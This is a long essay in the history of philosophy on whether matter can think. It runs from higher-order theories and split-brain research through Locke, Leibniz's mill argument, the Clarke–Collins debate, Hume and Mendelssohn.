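In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong accepted that no body could have the unity Plotinus describes, but denied that minds have it. He held that awareness of a thought is one process in the brain scanning another. He thought a machine could no more scan itself completely than a man could eat himself. According to Raza, Armstrong conceded that materialism would be false if awareness and thought did form a unity.

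Raza objects that any scanner can register a thought that is not there, whereas someone who is aware of thinking that the room is warm must be thinking it. Part of this certainty comes from the word "aware". Nobody can be aware of a fire that isn't burning, yet the fire and the person are separate things. If Armstrong's scanner registered a thought that was not there, we would refuse to call the result awareness. To rule the scanner out, Raza has to show that we can never seem to ourselves to be thinking something when we are not.

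Some judgments about one's own thoughts are plausibly guaranteed to be true, but the guarantee doesn't require an immaterial mind. Tyler Burge pointed out in 1988 that anyone who judges "I am thinking that the room is warm" thereby thinks that the room is warm, because the longer thought includes the shorter one. A sentence in ink can have the same guarantee. For example, "This sentence contains the word 'warm'" is true wherever anybody writes it.

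Raza's other objection is that representing a thought is not the same as being aware of it. A thermometer represents the temperature without being aware of anything. If we need a second representation to be aware of the first, it seems that we will need a third to be aware of the second. David Rosenthal's higher-order theory of consciousness stops this regress at the second stage. On his view, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. That thought is usually unconscious, so no third thought is required. Rosenthal has to accept that the higher-order thought might occur without the state it is about, in which case it would seem to the person that the state was there when it was not.

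Raza considers any such stopping point arbitrary, since nothing explains why awareness arises there rather than elsewhere in the chain. Rosenthal can reply that being conscious of something just is having the right sort of thought about it, and that a thermometer has no thoughts. This answers the regress objection. Whether it also explains awareness depends on whether someone could have all the right thoughts and still be aware of nothing, which people dispute.

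Uriah Kriegel tries to keep the unity that Armstrong gave up. In *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), he suggests that a conscious state represents itself through its parts. One part of the state represents a room, say, and a second part represents the first. By representing the first part, the second indirectly represents the whole state, as a painting of the front of a house is a painting of the house. Sextus would object that the second part still represents itself only indirectly. But if indirect self-representation is enough for self-knowledge, a thing with parts can have it.

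### Systems that refer to themselves

Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) that a self is a pattern of symbols in the brain that has come to refer to itself. He modeled this idea on a proof that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula of arithmetic, so that statements about numbers could also be read as statements about formulas. He then constructed a formula that, when read through the code, is about itself, although no single symbol in it is about the formula. The formula is true exactly if the system contains no proof of it.

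A simpler case is this instruction in ordinary English: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it will print the entire instruction, including the quotation marks. The unquoted half is an order, and the quoted half is the text to be printed. The whole instruction reproduces itself, although neither half can do so alone.

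This answers Sextus well, because the whole has the whole as its object, so nothing is missing and no regress begins. It also answers Proclus well, since the parts never have to occupy the same place. But a sheet of paper with the instruction on it knows nothing, and a reader has to connect the words with what they are about. Hofstadter thinks that symbols in a brain get their meaning from how they respond to the world and to one another, and that "I" refers to the loop that forms when they begin to track their own activity. If he is right, a system of mindless parts can represent itself as thinking. Raza would say of this loop what he says of the thermostat, and Hofstadter's examples from logic do not show that Raza is wrong, because they involve self-reference but not awareness.

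### Divided brains

Since the 1940s, surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. If self-knowledge is indivisible, this operation should not divide it. Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, traces the study of these patients back to experiments by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others in the 1960s and 1970s. The patient looks at a point on a screen while the experimenter flashes a picture to one side of it for a tenth of a second or less, too briefly for the eyes to move. The picture reaches the hemisphere opposite the side on which it appears. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

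In an experiment Sperry described in 1968, split-brain patients were shown a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. When he asked them to draw what they had seen, using the left hand and keeping it out of sight, they drew the dollar sign. When he asked what they had just drawn, they told him without hesitation that it was the question mark. They were wrong about a deliberate act they had just performed. According to Discover, Sperry and Gazzaniga held that each side of the brain can become aware of things and respond to them independently. If so, a surgeon can divide a person's self-knowledge by cutting a physical connection, which is hard to reconcile with a knower that has no parts.

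Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. The Psychologist reports that they tested two patients over several years, and that earlier evidence for split minds had been mostly descriptive. They showed the patients shapes and objects on either side, and the patients responded with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. On the traditional view, a patient should be able to speak only about things on the right and respond with the left hand only to things on the left. Instead, both patients knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they identified and located it far better than chance, however they responded. They also rated their confidence, and the way they responded made no difference even when they were confident. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) presents this as strong evidence against two conscious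 perceivers in one brain.

Mind Matters (2025), a site that defends the view that the mind is immaterial, cites Pinto's work alongside a 1987 study by Justine Sergent. She gave each hemisphere of two patients only part of the information needed for a decision, and the patients were right on most trials. But the operation leaves the hemispheres connected through deeper parts of the brain, so some information can still cross. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that each hemisphere in Pinto's patients also has some control over both hands and can pick up cues from movements the other has started. Two perceivers sharing a body might therefore look like one.

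Even on Pinto's own interpretation, the results pose a problem for Plotinus's argument. The two patients could not compare a picture on the left with a picture on the right. OUPblog describes them as single agents whose streams of perception remain unintegrated. Plotinus had inferred a single perceiver from our ability to grasp an object as a whole. If Pinto is right, each patient is a single perceiver who cannot do that across the middle of the visual field. So a single perceiver is not enough to explain the ability, which also seems to require an intact bundle of nerve fibres.

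UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Michael Miller Explores The Boundaries Of Split-Brain Consciousness* (2025) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which the two hemispheres stayed largely synchronised if even a small part of the corpus callosum was intact. Miller told UC Santa Barbara that full synchrony needs only a small bundle of the structure's fibres, which number about 250 million. An abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society gives the amount needed as less than a centimetre of the splenium, the rear section. The study had few participants, according to PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, though the differences between the groups were large.

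Christof Koch has cited partial and complete split-brain patients as support for integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness belongs to the most integrated network in the brain. The theory implies that if a surgeon cut the fibres one by one, a single mind would at some point become two. Miller's team measured synchrony between the hemispheres, not self-knowledge, so their results do not establish that this happens. A defender of the immaterial soul can also appeal to Śaṅkara's lamp and say that the fibres are only a condition for the soul's work. But the idea of a knower without parts gives no reason to expect that a centimetre of fibre could make so much difference.

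## Locke and Leibniz on thinking matter, 1690 to 1714

### Matter as size, shape and motion

Plotinus and Proclus argued that bodies cannot know themselves because bodies have parts. By the late seventeenth century, many philosophers held that these parts were solid particles with a size, a shape and some motion, and that one particle could change another only by pushing it. Paul Lodge (2014) calls this mechanical matter in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*. In a clock, for example, a falling weight turns one wheel, whose teeth turn the next, and anyone who knows the shapes of the wheels can work out how the hands will move.

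Lucretius had already explained the world as small bodies in motion. But by 1670 mathematicians had worked out rules for collisions, and most people assumed that the same rules held for bodies too small to see. This gave the argument against thinking matter its modern form. If the list of things that particles can do is short and complete, a critic can ask whether any combination of those things could amount to a thought. John Locke and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both answered that none could, but they drew different conclusions about human beings.

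### Locke's unthinking particles

Locke gives his argument in the chapter on God's existence in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, IV.x). He reasons that something must have existed from eternity, since nothing comes from nothing, and asks whether it could have been matter without thought. A pebble alone in the universe, he says, could never set itself moving. Even if matter had always been in motion, it could produce only new shapes and sizes, never knowledge. Dividing matter more finely would not help, because the smallest particles "knock, impel, and resist one another, just as the greater do".

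Locke then turns to people who believe in a thinking God but suppose that God is material. If every particle of matter thought, there would be an infinity of gods. If only one atom did, nobody could say why that atom should differ from the rest. The remaining possibility is a system of particles that do not think individually, and Locke argues against it as follows (IV.x.16):

1. Unthinking particles that come together gain nothing except new positions relative to one another.
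2. New positions cannot give them thought.
3. So no system of unthinking particles can think merely because of how they are put together.

When a clockmaker assembles a clock, its wheels also gain only new positions, yet the clock keeps time and a heap of the same wheels does not. Locke therefore needs a reason to think that thought is unlike timekeeping.

A clock also has to move, and Locke discusses motion in the next section. He argues that if thought resulted from the motions of particles, it could not guide those motions. Since no particle knows where it or any other is going, he says, the resulting thoughts would be accidental and could not be wise. But Leibniz designed a calculating machine and demonstrated it in London in 1673. When such a machine multiplies correctly, its wheels give the right answer because of how their maker shaped them, without any thought guiding them. Locke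 could reply that this machine had a maker with a mind. That is a good reply to the claim that God could be a machine, since God would have no maker, but it does not show that human beings are not machines.

Locke held that the position of material parts could never yield thought. He often appeals to what we can conceive, but Stewart Duncan argues in *Locke, God, and Materialism* that his real reason was the principle that nothing can produce something more perfect than itself. Locke ranked thinking above any shape or motion, and he says that the first being must contain "all the perfections that can ever after exist". Ralph Cudworth, a Cambridge philosopher whose work Locke knew, had similarly argued that a mind produced by mindless atoms would be something made from nothing.

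This principle is close to Zeno's premise that nothing without reason can generate a rational being, and it is just as open to doubt. Duncan mentions the puzzle of whether Locke must deny that children can be more perfect than their parents. He also points out that the principle concerns what brings a thing into existence, while the argument about position concerns what a thing consists of. Locke seems to have treated these as the same question.

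### Thought that God adds to matter

In an earlier chapter (IV.iii.6), Locke says that we may never know whether a merely material being can think. He sees no contradiction in God's giving "some degrees of sense, perception, and thought" to suitable systems of senseless matter. He calls this "superadding". God might instead join an immaterial thinking substance to the body, but Locke finds that almost equally hard to understand. He adds that we already have to accept that motions in our bodies produce pain and ideas of colour, though nobody can conceive how. This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects thinking matter only because it is mysterious, since people who believe in immaterial souls also have to connect motions with feelings.

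William Molyneux, an Irish friend of Locke's, told him in 1693 that some readers thought the two chapters contradicted each other. Molyneux disagreed, because he read one chapter as allowing that God might make matter think and the other as denying that unthinking matter could be God. Locke still added a passage to the later chapter to prevent the confusion. Duncan also considers the chapters consistent, because superadded thought would come from a thinking God and so would not violate the principle about perfections.

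Locke therefore accepts step 2 of the general argument, that no arrangement of unthinking parts yields thought by itself. He rejects step 1, because God might have given a material thing a power that does not follow from its parts and their arrangement. So he cannot conclude that what thinks in us is immaterial. But he also holds that thought must ultimately come from a mind, so his position is not naturalism. His friend Anthony Collins later defended thinking matter against Samuel Clarke.

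Scholars disagree about how superaddition would work. On one reading, God simply wills that certain bodies think, and nothing in the bodies explains why they do. On another, God arranges the particles or changes their inner nature, so that the body's own nature explains its thinking. Duncan prefers the first reading, because on the second an unthinking nature would give rise to thought, which Locke rules out. On the first reading, superaddition would resemble strong emergence, with God's will in place of a special law of nature. This makes Locke consistent, but the arrangement of the particles would then not help explain thought, since God could presumably give the power directly to a pebble.

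### The mill

Leibniz thought Locke had conceded too much, and replied in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he wrote in the early 1700s but never published. His most famous argument on the subject is in section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), a short summary of his philosophy. He imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, he says, we would find only "parts that push one another" and never anything to explain a perception. He concludes that we should look for perception in a simple substance, meaning one without parts, and not in a machine.

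The enlargement is fair if small bodies follow the same rules as large ones. In a 1702 letter to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz makes the same point without enlarging anything. Even if our eyes could see the smallest parts of bodies, he writes, we would be no closer to finding the origin of perception. Lodge points out that the mill therefore adds no premise to the argument. It only helps the reader see how little is available for a mechanical explanation. Leibniz complains that a visitor to the mill could not explain thoughts. Some philosophers have taken him to mean that the visitor would not see any, but Lodge finds no support for this in the text.

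Tim Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, says that Leibniz's "perception" is closer to what we now call thought or intentionality than to seeing and hearing. Leibniz also believed that most perceptions are unconscious. So he was using the mill to ask how a machine could represent anything at all, although people often quote it in discussions of felt experience.

Leibniz does not explain in this passage why the visitor must fail, or why that failure would show that machines cannot perceive. His other writings suggest several answers.

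### Many things in one

The letter to Bayle describes a conversation with John Toland, an Irish freethinker. According to Leibniz, Toland claimed that matter can become able to think just as it can become round. Leibniz answered with the example of a mirror. The image in a mirror may be very accurate, and traces in the brain could be no more accurate, but the mirror perceives nothing. He then defines perception as "the expression of a multitude in a unity". In his sense, one thing expresses another when there is a regular match between them, as there is between a map and a city. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds the following argument in the letter:

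1. To perceive is to express many things in one simple thing.
2. A mill, a mirror or a brain may express many things, but it is not simple.
3. So mills, mirrors and brains do not perceive.

The argument is valid, but no materialist would accept the first premise. Duncan suggests that Leibniz was explaining to himself and Bayle why Toland was wrong, without expecting to persuade Toland.

Lodge thinks the same reasoning probably lies behind the *Monadology*, where Leibniz defines perception three sections before the mill. Crane agrees, and concludes that Leibniz meant the mill only to illustrate what follows from the definition, not to refute materialism. Duncan objects that sections 16 and 17 argue for the definition and so cannot assume it. If Lodge and Crane are right, the mill gives a materialist no reason to abandon materialism.

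The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* offers a reason for the definition on Leibniz's behalf. The top of a mirror represents the top of a person's body, the bottom represents the feet, and the whole image is just a collection of these smaller images. Someone who perceives the person has one unified representation. This resembles Plotinus's example of a face whose eyes and mouth reach different perceivers. But material representations do not always divide in this way. The word "dog" stands for a dog, and none of its letters stands for the dog's head. This example shows that a thing with parts can represent something as a whole, but it does not show that matter can perceive, because a word needs a reader.

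Leibniz himself appeals to experience in section 16, where he says that even our slightest thought has some variety in its object. That is true when we think of a warm room, for instance, but variety in what we think of does not show that the thinker has no parts.

Margaret Wilson proposed that the unity Leibniz had in mind was the unity of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* similarly takes him to argue that matter, being infinitely divisible, can never form the single "I" that has our perceptions. Lodge replies that this cannot be Leibniz's reason for saying that machines do not perceive, since Leibniz thought many things perceive without being conscious.

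### Nothing inexplicable in nature

The preface to the *New Essays* contains a different argument, which does not mention simple things:

1. Nobody can conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce thought.
2. Whatever belongs to a thing naturally can be explained from that thing's nature, at least by someone who knows enough.
3. So matter does not think naturally.
4. We should not explain the ordinary course of nature by miracles.
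5. So what thinks in us is not matter.

Leibniz's example of a property we can explain in this way is shape, because being round is a way of being extended in space. He denies that thinking is a way of being extended. Premise 4 is his answer to Locke, since he regards superadded thought as a permanent miracle. He bases premise 2 on his belief that God would not create arbitrary connections, but a naturalist might accept it because they reject strong emergence. This version of the mill argument is the closest to the general argument against naturalism. Premise 2 plays the same role as step 1, and premise 1 is step 2 applied to mechanical matter.

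Premise 1 is the weak point. Leibniz admits that "we must not deny what we cannot understand" and claims the right to deny only what is absolutely unintelligible, but he gives no reliable way to tell the difference. This is a serious problem because, as Duncan says, the same kind of argument led Leibniz to a false conclusion about gravity. Shortly before discussing thought, he argues against Isaac Newton's theory that matter has no natural power of attraction, since nobody can explain mechanically how one body attracts another across empty space. Yet planets do curve around the sun, and no particles push them into their orbits.

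Leibniz went wrong about gravity because he allowed only mechanical explanations, and he may have gone wrong about thought for the same reason. But Duncan warns that adding other physical forces might not make thought any easier to explain. A visitor to a mill whose parts attracted one another might be just as puzzled. Moreover, every particle of matter has gravity, so physicists could treat it as a basic property, whereas only a few arrangements of matter appear to think. Someone who treats thought as a basic power like gravity must either attribute some form of it to all matter (panpsychism) or say that it appears only in certain arrangements (strong emergence).

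Lodge doubts that Leibniz would have relied on such an argument. In a 1702 reply to Bayle, Leibniz says that we cannot prove something impossible merely by saying we cannot conceive it, and that we must also show where it conflicts with reason. Duncan thinks that Leibniz had a further reason, his definition of perception, but knew his opponents would reject it, and so invited them to consider the mill and agree that nothing in it could explain a thought. This account is plausible, but it means that Leibniz gives no argument to a reader who does not share that intuition.

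### Action and passive matter

According to Marleen Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, Leibniz's reason had nothing to do with unity. He thought that perception is active and matter is passive. Lodge finds this reasoning in several of his texts, including a short piece called "On the Souls of Men and Beasts", though he thinks that the *Monadology* relies on unity. It goes roughly as follows:

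1. Every natural property of a thing is a limited form of its nature, as being round is a limited form of being extended.
2. Mechanical matter is passive by nature. It fills space, resists other bodies and receives motion, but never begins any change itself.
3. Perceiving is an activity.
4. So mechanical matter does not naturally perceive.

This version meets Leibniz's own standard because it makes clear where the conflict lies. If matter is wholly passive, limiting or rearranging it can't make it active. It was also a good argument against Locke, because he had himself written that matter as such has no activity.

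Toland could reject the second premise, and in his *Letters to Serena* (1704) he argued that matter is active by nature. Later physics is closer to his view. Electric charges attract and repel, and a muon decays without anything striking it. Leibniz also denied that real things are purely passive. He was attacking a conception of matter that he thought incomplete. His attack succeeds if perceiving is an activity, but a naturalist today does not need to defend that conception.

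Rozemond also finds traces of an argument that perception is an internal action, in which a thing acts on itself. In the letter to Bayle, Leibniz says that thought is "an action of one thing on itself" and that shapes and motions could never provide the basis for such an action. The argument would be:

1. In thinking, a thing acts on itself.
2. In a machine, each part acts only on other parts.
3. So no machine thinks.

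Proclus and Aquinas had argued in much the same way. A materialist can again reply that a body acts on itself when one of its parts acts on another. Leibniz could rule out this reply only by assuming that the thinker is simple, which the materialist denies.

### Walking among water molecules

A common objection to the mill is that it begs the question. Crane explains that Leibniz's opponents believe perception is explained by parts pushing one another, so Leibniz cannot refute them by observing that a visitor to the mill would find only such parts. Crane illustrates this with a comparison from John Searle, whose Chinese room is a later, similar thought experiment. Someone small enough to walk around the parts of a water molecule would find nothing to explain why water is wet, yet water's molecular structure does explain it.

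The comparison works because wetness involves many molecules. Water wets a glass because its molecules cling to the glass as well as to one another. Someone could work out that water will spread over the surface from the strength of these attractions, but not from looking around inside one molecule. Leibniz's visitor may be in the same position as someone looking inside the molecule. A visitor to a real mill who had never heard of flour might notice only turning wheels and stones, even though these fully explain how grain becomes flour.

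Wetness, in Searle's sense, is a matter of how water moves and clings to things. Leibniz never doubted that moving parts can explain other motions. He told Bayle that a machine could produce "the most wonderful things in the world" and denied only that it could perceive them. Searle's comparison shows that the visitor's failure to find perception in the mill is poor evidence for this denial. But it does not show that perception is like wetness, and explaining how water moves does not explain how a thought can be about something.

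The objection from water most weakens the argument from inexplicability, which depends on what we can conceive when we inspect the machine. The arguments from simplicity and from activity do not depend on this, but the argument from simplicity requires that perceivers have no parts, and the argument from activity requires that matter is passive. The argument from inexplicability can still be put in a conditional form. If nature contains no inexplicable connections, and if nobody could derive understanding even from a complete physics, then what understands in us is not wholly physical. The mill does not establish the second condition, so a modern defender of Leibniz has to find other support for it.

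A version of Leibniz's question also applies to his own theory. He held that the world ultimately consists of simple, mind-like substances, which he called monads, and that a monad contains nothing except perceptions and their changes. So if we could look inside a monad, we would find nothing to explain a perception either. Leibniz could answer that perceiving is the nature of a monad and needs no explanation, but then he takes as basic what he asked the materialist to explain. Locke had warned against this kind of reasoning in a passage he added to a later edition of the *Essay*, where he complained of people who find one view of the soul inconceivable and "throw themselves violently into the contrary hypothesis", although it is just as hard to understand.

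## Whether a whole can have a power its parts lack, 1706 to 1781

### Clarke's argument from divisible matter

Locke had allowed that God might give the power of thought to a system of unthinking particles. In 1706 Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and ally of Isaac Newton, tried to prove that no system of particles could have this power. He was answering Henry Dodwell, a biblical scholar who had argued that the soul would perish at death unless God intervened. Clarke thought the best reason, apart from scripture, to expect the soul to perish was that it might be material, so he published an argument that matter cannot be conscious. Anthony Collins, a wealthy freethinker who had befriended Locke in Locke's last years, wrote a reply. Robin Attfield reports in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (1977) that their exchange continued into 1708, ran to more than 400 pages and went through six editions.

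Clarke and Collins argued about consciousness rather than understanding. Clarke took the word, in its strict sense, to mean the act by which a person knows that they are thinking, while Collins used it for any actual thinking.

Clarke argues that nobody would say three particles, or three hundred, make one conscious being when they are a mile apart. Moving them until they touch would not make them "less truly distinct beings", so he cannot see how any arrangement could make them one thinker. But the lenses of a telescope also remain distinct in their tube, and together they show the moons of Jupiter, which they could not do a mile apart, so Clarke needed a general reason why arrangement never gives a whole a new power.

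He offered one after Collins mentioned roses. A rose can produce a sweet scent in us, Collins said, though none of its particles can do so alone. Clarke replied that what we call the qualities of things fall into three classes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) sets out:

- Real qualities, such as size and motion, belong to the thing itself. In a compound, they are the sum or result of qualities of the same kind in the parts.
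- Heat, light, taste and sound are effects that the thing has on a perceiver, and they really belong to the perceiver.
- Magnetism and gravity are only names for the effects of certain motions.

Consciousness must be a real quality, since it is present in whoever is conscious. Clarke's argument is then:

1. Every real quality of a compound is the sum or result of qualities of the same kind in its parts.
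2. Everything material is a compound, since God at least could divide it.
3. Consciousness is a real quality, but it is not the sum or result of many smaller consciousnesses.
4. So whatever is conscious is not material.

The third premise is plausible, because a person does not seem to be made up of smaller thinkers. The first premise holds for the height of a wall, which is the sum of the heights of the bricks and mortar. But Clarke defended that premise by reclassifying every apparent exception. He said the scent of a rose belongs to the person who smells it, and he explained gravity by God's continual action on bodies. If he could always do this, no example could count against the first premise.

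But he was right that consciousness cannot belong to the second class. A rose may be fragrant only to someone who smells it, but nobody is conscious merely because someone else perceives them as conscious.

### Collins on the clock and the eye

Collins answered in a 1707 pamphlet, part of which James Barham and John Keck reprint in *Does Matter Think?*. He called Clarke's reasoning an argument from ignorance, because Clarke had listed the powers of matter he knew about and concluded that matter could have no others. Collins said that to prove his case, Clarke would have to show that no material system could have any power except a sum of powers of the same kind in its parts.

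Collins then described another sort of power that a system might have. Particles with different powers could unite in a single operation that none of them performs alone. A clock works this way, because no piece of it is a clock. The powers of the parts would cause the new power, so it would not come from nothing. Similarly, each particle in a brain might have the power to contribute to thinking but have no consciousness when separated from the rest.

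He also considered the hypothesis that all matter is alike and that things differ only in how their matter is organised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he preferred this hypothesis. His best example was the eye. However we divide a piece of matter, each fragment still has a size and may still be moving. But if we "divide or vary the least part of the Eye", he wrote, the eye can no longer contribute to seeing. So the eye's power is not spread through its parts as its size is.

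Clarke replied that the eye's power was only a name, not a real quality. This is hard to believe, because a surgeon who damages the eye can take that power away.

Clarke also held that an "individual" power, meaning one not made up of lesser powers, can exist only in a being without parts. Collins answered that nobody had proved consciousness to be a power of this kind, and that thinking might seem to us a single act even if many things contribute to it.

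Collins was right about the burden of proof. Clarke claimed to have a demonstration, so a possibility he had not ruled out was enough to defeat it. But Collins offered only a possibility. A clockmaker can explain how springs and wheels move the hands, whereas Collins never said which powers of particles contribute to thinking, or how. The clock's power is weakly emergent, but we cannot tell from his examples whether consciousness would be weakly emergent too or would need a special law.

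Anthony Collins had no word for the idea that a whole can have a power its parts lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Anthony Collins* says that George Henry Lewes first used "emergence" in a philosophical sense in 1875.

### Numerical and generical powers

The dispute now turned on what Clarke meant by qualities "of the same kind". Collins said that the phrase had two meanings. Taken "numerically", a power is a specific one, such as roundness. Taken "generically", it is the whole family to which the specific power belongs, such as shape. Attfield quotes the passage, and its examples work as follows:

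| Whole | Specific power | Family | What the parts have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round body | Being round | Shape | Shapes that are not round |
| Eye | Contributing to sight | Motion | Other motions |
| Musical instrument | Producing harmony | Motion | Other motions |
| Brain, in Collins's view | Being conscious | Motion | Motions that are not conscious |

If Clarke meant that a whole and its parts must have the same specific power, his premise is false, because a round body need not have round parts. If he meant only that they must have powers of the same general kind, Collins accepted the premise but thought it did not undermine his view. Consciousness could then be one kind of motion that results from other kinds of motion in the parts, just as roundness results from shapes that are not round.

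Clarke replied that a circle and its arcs satisfy the same equation, so they are of the same kind in the sense he needed. His argument works only if we divide the circle into arcs. A builder can make a very nearly round tower from straight-edged bricks. Clarke also said that harmony is only sound in the listener's mind and only motion in the instrument. In both places it results from things of its own kind, since the single notes are also sounds and motions.

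Once Collins had agreed that the powers of a whole and its parts must belong to the same family, he needed a family that included both consciousness and the powers of particles. He suggested motion, which few readers could believe. Clarke's most effective reply was to deny that consciousness is a kind of motion. He quoted the materialist Thomas Hobbes to the effect that motion can result only in "mere Motion still". Motions have a speed and a direction, and it is hard to see what the speed or direction of a belief could be.

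Scholars disagree about how much Collins conceded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marleen Rozemond thinks that he conceded the decisive point and then retreated to an unattractive view on which consciousness is a mode of motion. The encyclopedia itself argues that he conceded nothing, since he introduced the distinction to explain Clarke's mistake. His wording gives this reading some support, because he agreed only that the "known Powers of Matter" are sums of powers of the same family. Matter might still have unknown powers from which consciousness results, but this is only a possibility, and Collins had started from it.

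### The extended soul and the verdict

Collins's best reply to Clarke concerned the soul. Clarke accepted that souls are extended, because he believed that whatever exists must be somewhere and that a soul with no extension in space could hardly move a body. Collins pointed out that God could then divide a soul, as he could an atom, so by Clarke's own reasoning the soul would be a compound and could not be conscious. Collins added that if God had instead made the soul naturally indivisible, he could have done the same for some matter, which could then think.

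Clarke answered that some extended things cannot be pulled apart. One region of space cannot be separated from another, for example. But this does not give the soul the unity he wanted. The left half of a room cannot move away from the right half, yet they are still two regions. Clarke had originally objected that particles remain distinct even when they touch, and the two halves of an extended soul are distinct in the same way.

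They also disagreed about memory. Clarke argued that a brain cannot truly remember what it did long ago, because other particles have replaced the ones that were there. Collins supposed that at forty he remembers being carried to a fair at five, though none of his original particles remain. He said that each time he recalls the fair, he imprints the idea again before too many particles have gone, and that if he doesn't, he forgets. This gives the materialist an advantage, because it explains forgetting, which an unchanging soul does not. But it does not explain how anyone becomes conscious of the record that survives.

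Attfield thinks Clarke had the better of the argument with Collins, given what both men accepted. Both held Locke's division of qualities, on which bodies really have only qualities like size, shape, solidity and motion. A whole's measurable qualities, like these, can usually be worked out from those of its parts, and consciousness does not seem to be such a quality. So anyone who held this theory of matter had good reason to side with Clarke.

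But Attfield rejects Clarke's premise. A horse can run, and no physiologist explains this by finding a power to run in its nerves or muscles. Its muscles contract, its bones turn at the joints, and an animal built this way can run. Clarke's premise is stronger than step 1 of the general argument against naturalism. Step 1 requires only that a whole's properties follow from the parts and their arrangement, while Clarke added that the parts must have properties of the same kind. The horse is a counterexample to this addition but not to step 1. To reach his conclusion without the addition, Clarke would have to show that consciousness does not follow from any properties of the parts, whatever their kind. This is step 2, and his only separate argument for it was that thought is unlike motion.

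Attfield goes further, arguing that some qualities of a horse or a clock do not follow even from a full description of the parts and how they fit together. He says we could describe all the parts of a clock in their places and suppose, without contradiction, that it cannot show the time. This is true if the description leaves out the laws of mechanics. If the laws are included, the movement of the hands does follow, so the clock does not support strong emergence.

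Attfield does not think Collins was right either. He concludes that consciousness is an irreducible quality of a whole human being or animal, not of a brain. He sees no reason why an animal that can live and run could not also think. This view avoids Clarke's immaterial soul, but explaining why some animals think and oysters apparently do not still requires looking at how they are made.

### Hume on causes unlike their effects

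Clarke's demand that wholes and parts have the same kind of quality depended on the view that an effect can contain only what was already in its cause. If so, unthinking particles cannot produce thought. *Can Matter Think?*, Rozemond's article on the correspondence, traces Clarke's rejection of emergence to this view. He reminded Collins that Locke had relied on such a principle to prove that God exists, and Collins replied that Locke allowed God to make exceptions.

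David Hume rejected the principle itself in *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He first states the case against thinking matter. However we divide or move a body, we seem to get only smaller bodies and different motions. It seems absurd that circular motion should be merely motion, while elliptical motion is also a passion or a moral reflection. Hume says that few people have been able to resist this argument, but that nothing is easier to refute.

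Hume replies that we never perceive any connection between a cause and its effect. We learn what causes what only by finding that one kind of event regularly accompanies another. If we put equal weights on the two ends of a lever, we have to observe that their motion depends on their distance from the centre, because nothing we can find in the weights themselves tells us so. Hume made the same point in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748; Renascence Editions), where he wrote that solidity, extension and motion are "all complete in themselves" and never point to any other event. So we cannot rule out a cause before observation just because it is unlike its effect. Since we observe that changes in our bodies regularly bring changes in our thoughts and feelings, Hume concludes that motion can and does cause thought.

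This is a good answer to Zeno, who held that only something with reason can generate a rational being, and to anyone who says that motion can cause only motion. It answers Clarke less completely, because a thing need not consist of what causes it. Hail can dent a car roof, for example, without being part of the dent. Clarke could agree that a pinprick causes pain and still say that the pain is in an immaterial soul.

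Hume would have dismissed the question of what substance has our thoughts, because he believed we have no clear idea of such a substance. He held that each perception is a distinct thing and could exist without a thinker. Attfield objects that we cannot pick out a particular thought unless we can say whose it is. If Attfield is right, Hume's reasoning does not let us avoid the question of what kind of thing thinks.

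Hume also rejected the assumption that had caused difficulty for Clarke, that whatever exists must be somewhere. He said that a moral reflection cannot be to the right or left of a passion, and concluded that most perceptions exist without being anywhere. He used this against materialists who give every thought a place in the body. But he thought that the perception of a table is itself extended, with a top and edges, and asked immaterialists how it could belong to a soul without parts. His argument against the immaterialists is doubtful, because someone can perceive a long table without anything long being in the mind, just as the word "long" can describe long things without being a long word.

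Hume's defence has a drawback for naturalists. He removes the special mystery about brains and thoughts by arguing that nobody can see why any cause has the effect it does. The connection between a brain and its thoughts might then be one more regularity, which we discover by observation and cannot derive from anything else. Believers in strong emergence hold much the same view. Anyone who wants to show that understanding follows from the arrangement of a brain, as adding follows from the wiring of a half-adder, needs a further argument.

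### Mendelssohn on order and comparison

Moses Mendelssohn rewrote Plato's *Phaedo* for readers of his own time in *Phædon; or, the Death of Socrates* (1767). In his version, Simmias suspects that thinking is a property of a skilfully formed body, like harmony or health. Socrates replies that a whole made by putting parts together can have only two things that no part has alone: an order among the parts, and a power that results from their separate powers.

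Mendelssohn begins with order. No single note is harmonious, and a symmetrical building may consist of irregular stones. Collins had used similar examples to defend materialism, but Mendelssohn uses them against it. He argues that harmony and symmetry consist in how things compare with one another, and that only a mind compares. Without a mind, the building is "a mere heap of stones" and the nightingale's song is no better than the screech of an owl. He concludes that order is a product of thinking, and that thinking therefore cannot arise from order.

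The second possibility is that thinking is a power of the whole. Mendelssohn admits that a whole can seem to have a power unlike those of its parts. If two colours are too close together for the eye to separate, we see a third. But the two colours have not changed, and the third exists only for the viewer. Apart from how it appears to someone, the power of a whole is just the powers of its parts as they modify and limit one another. A power unlike those of the parts therefore requires a mind to which it appears, so it cannot be what first produces a mind.

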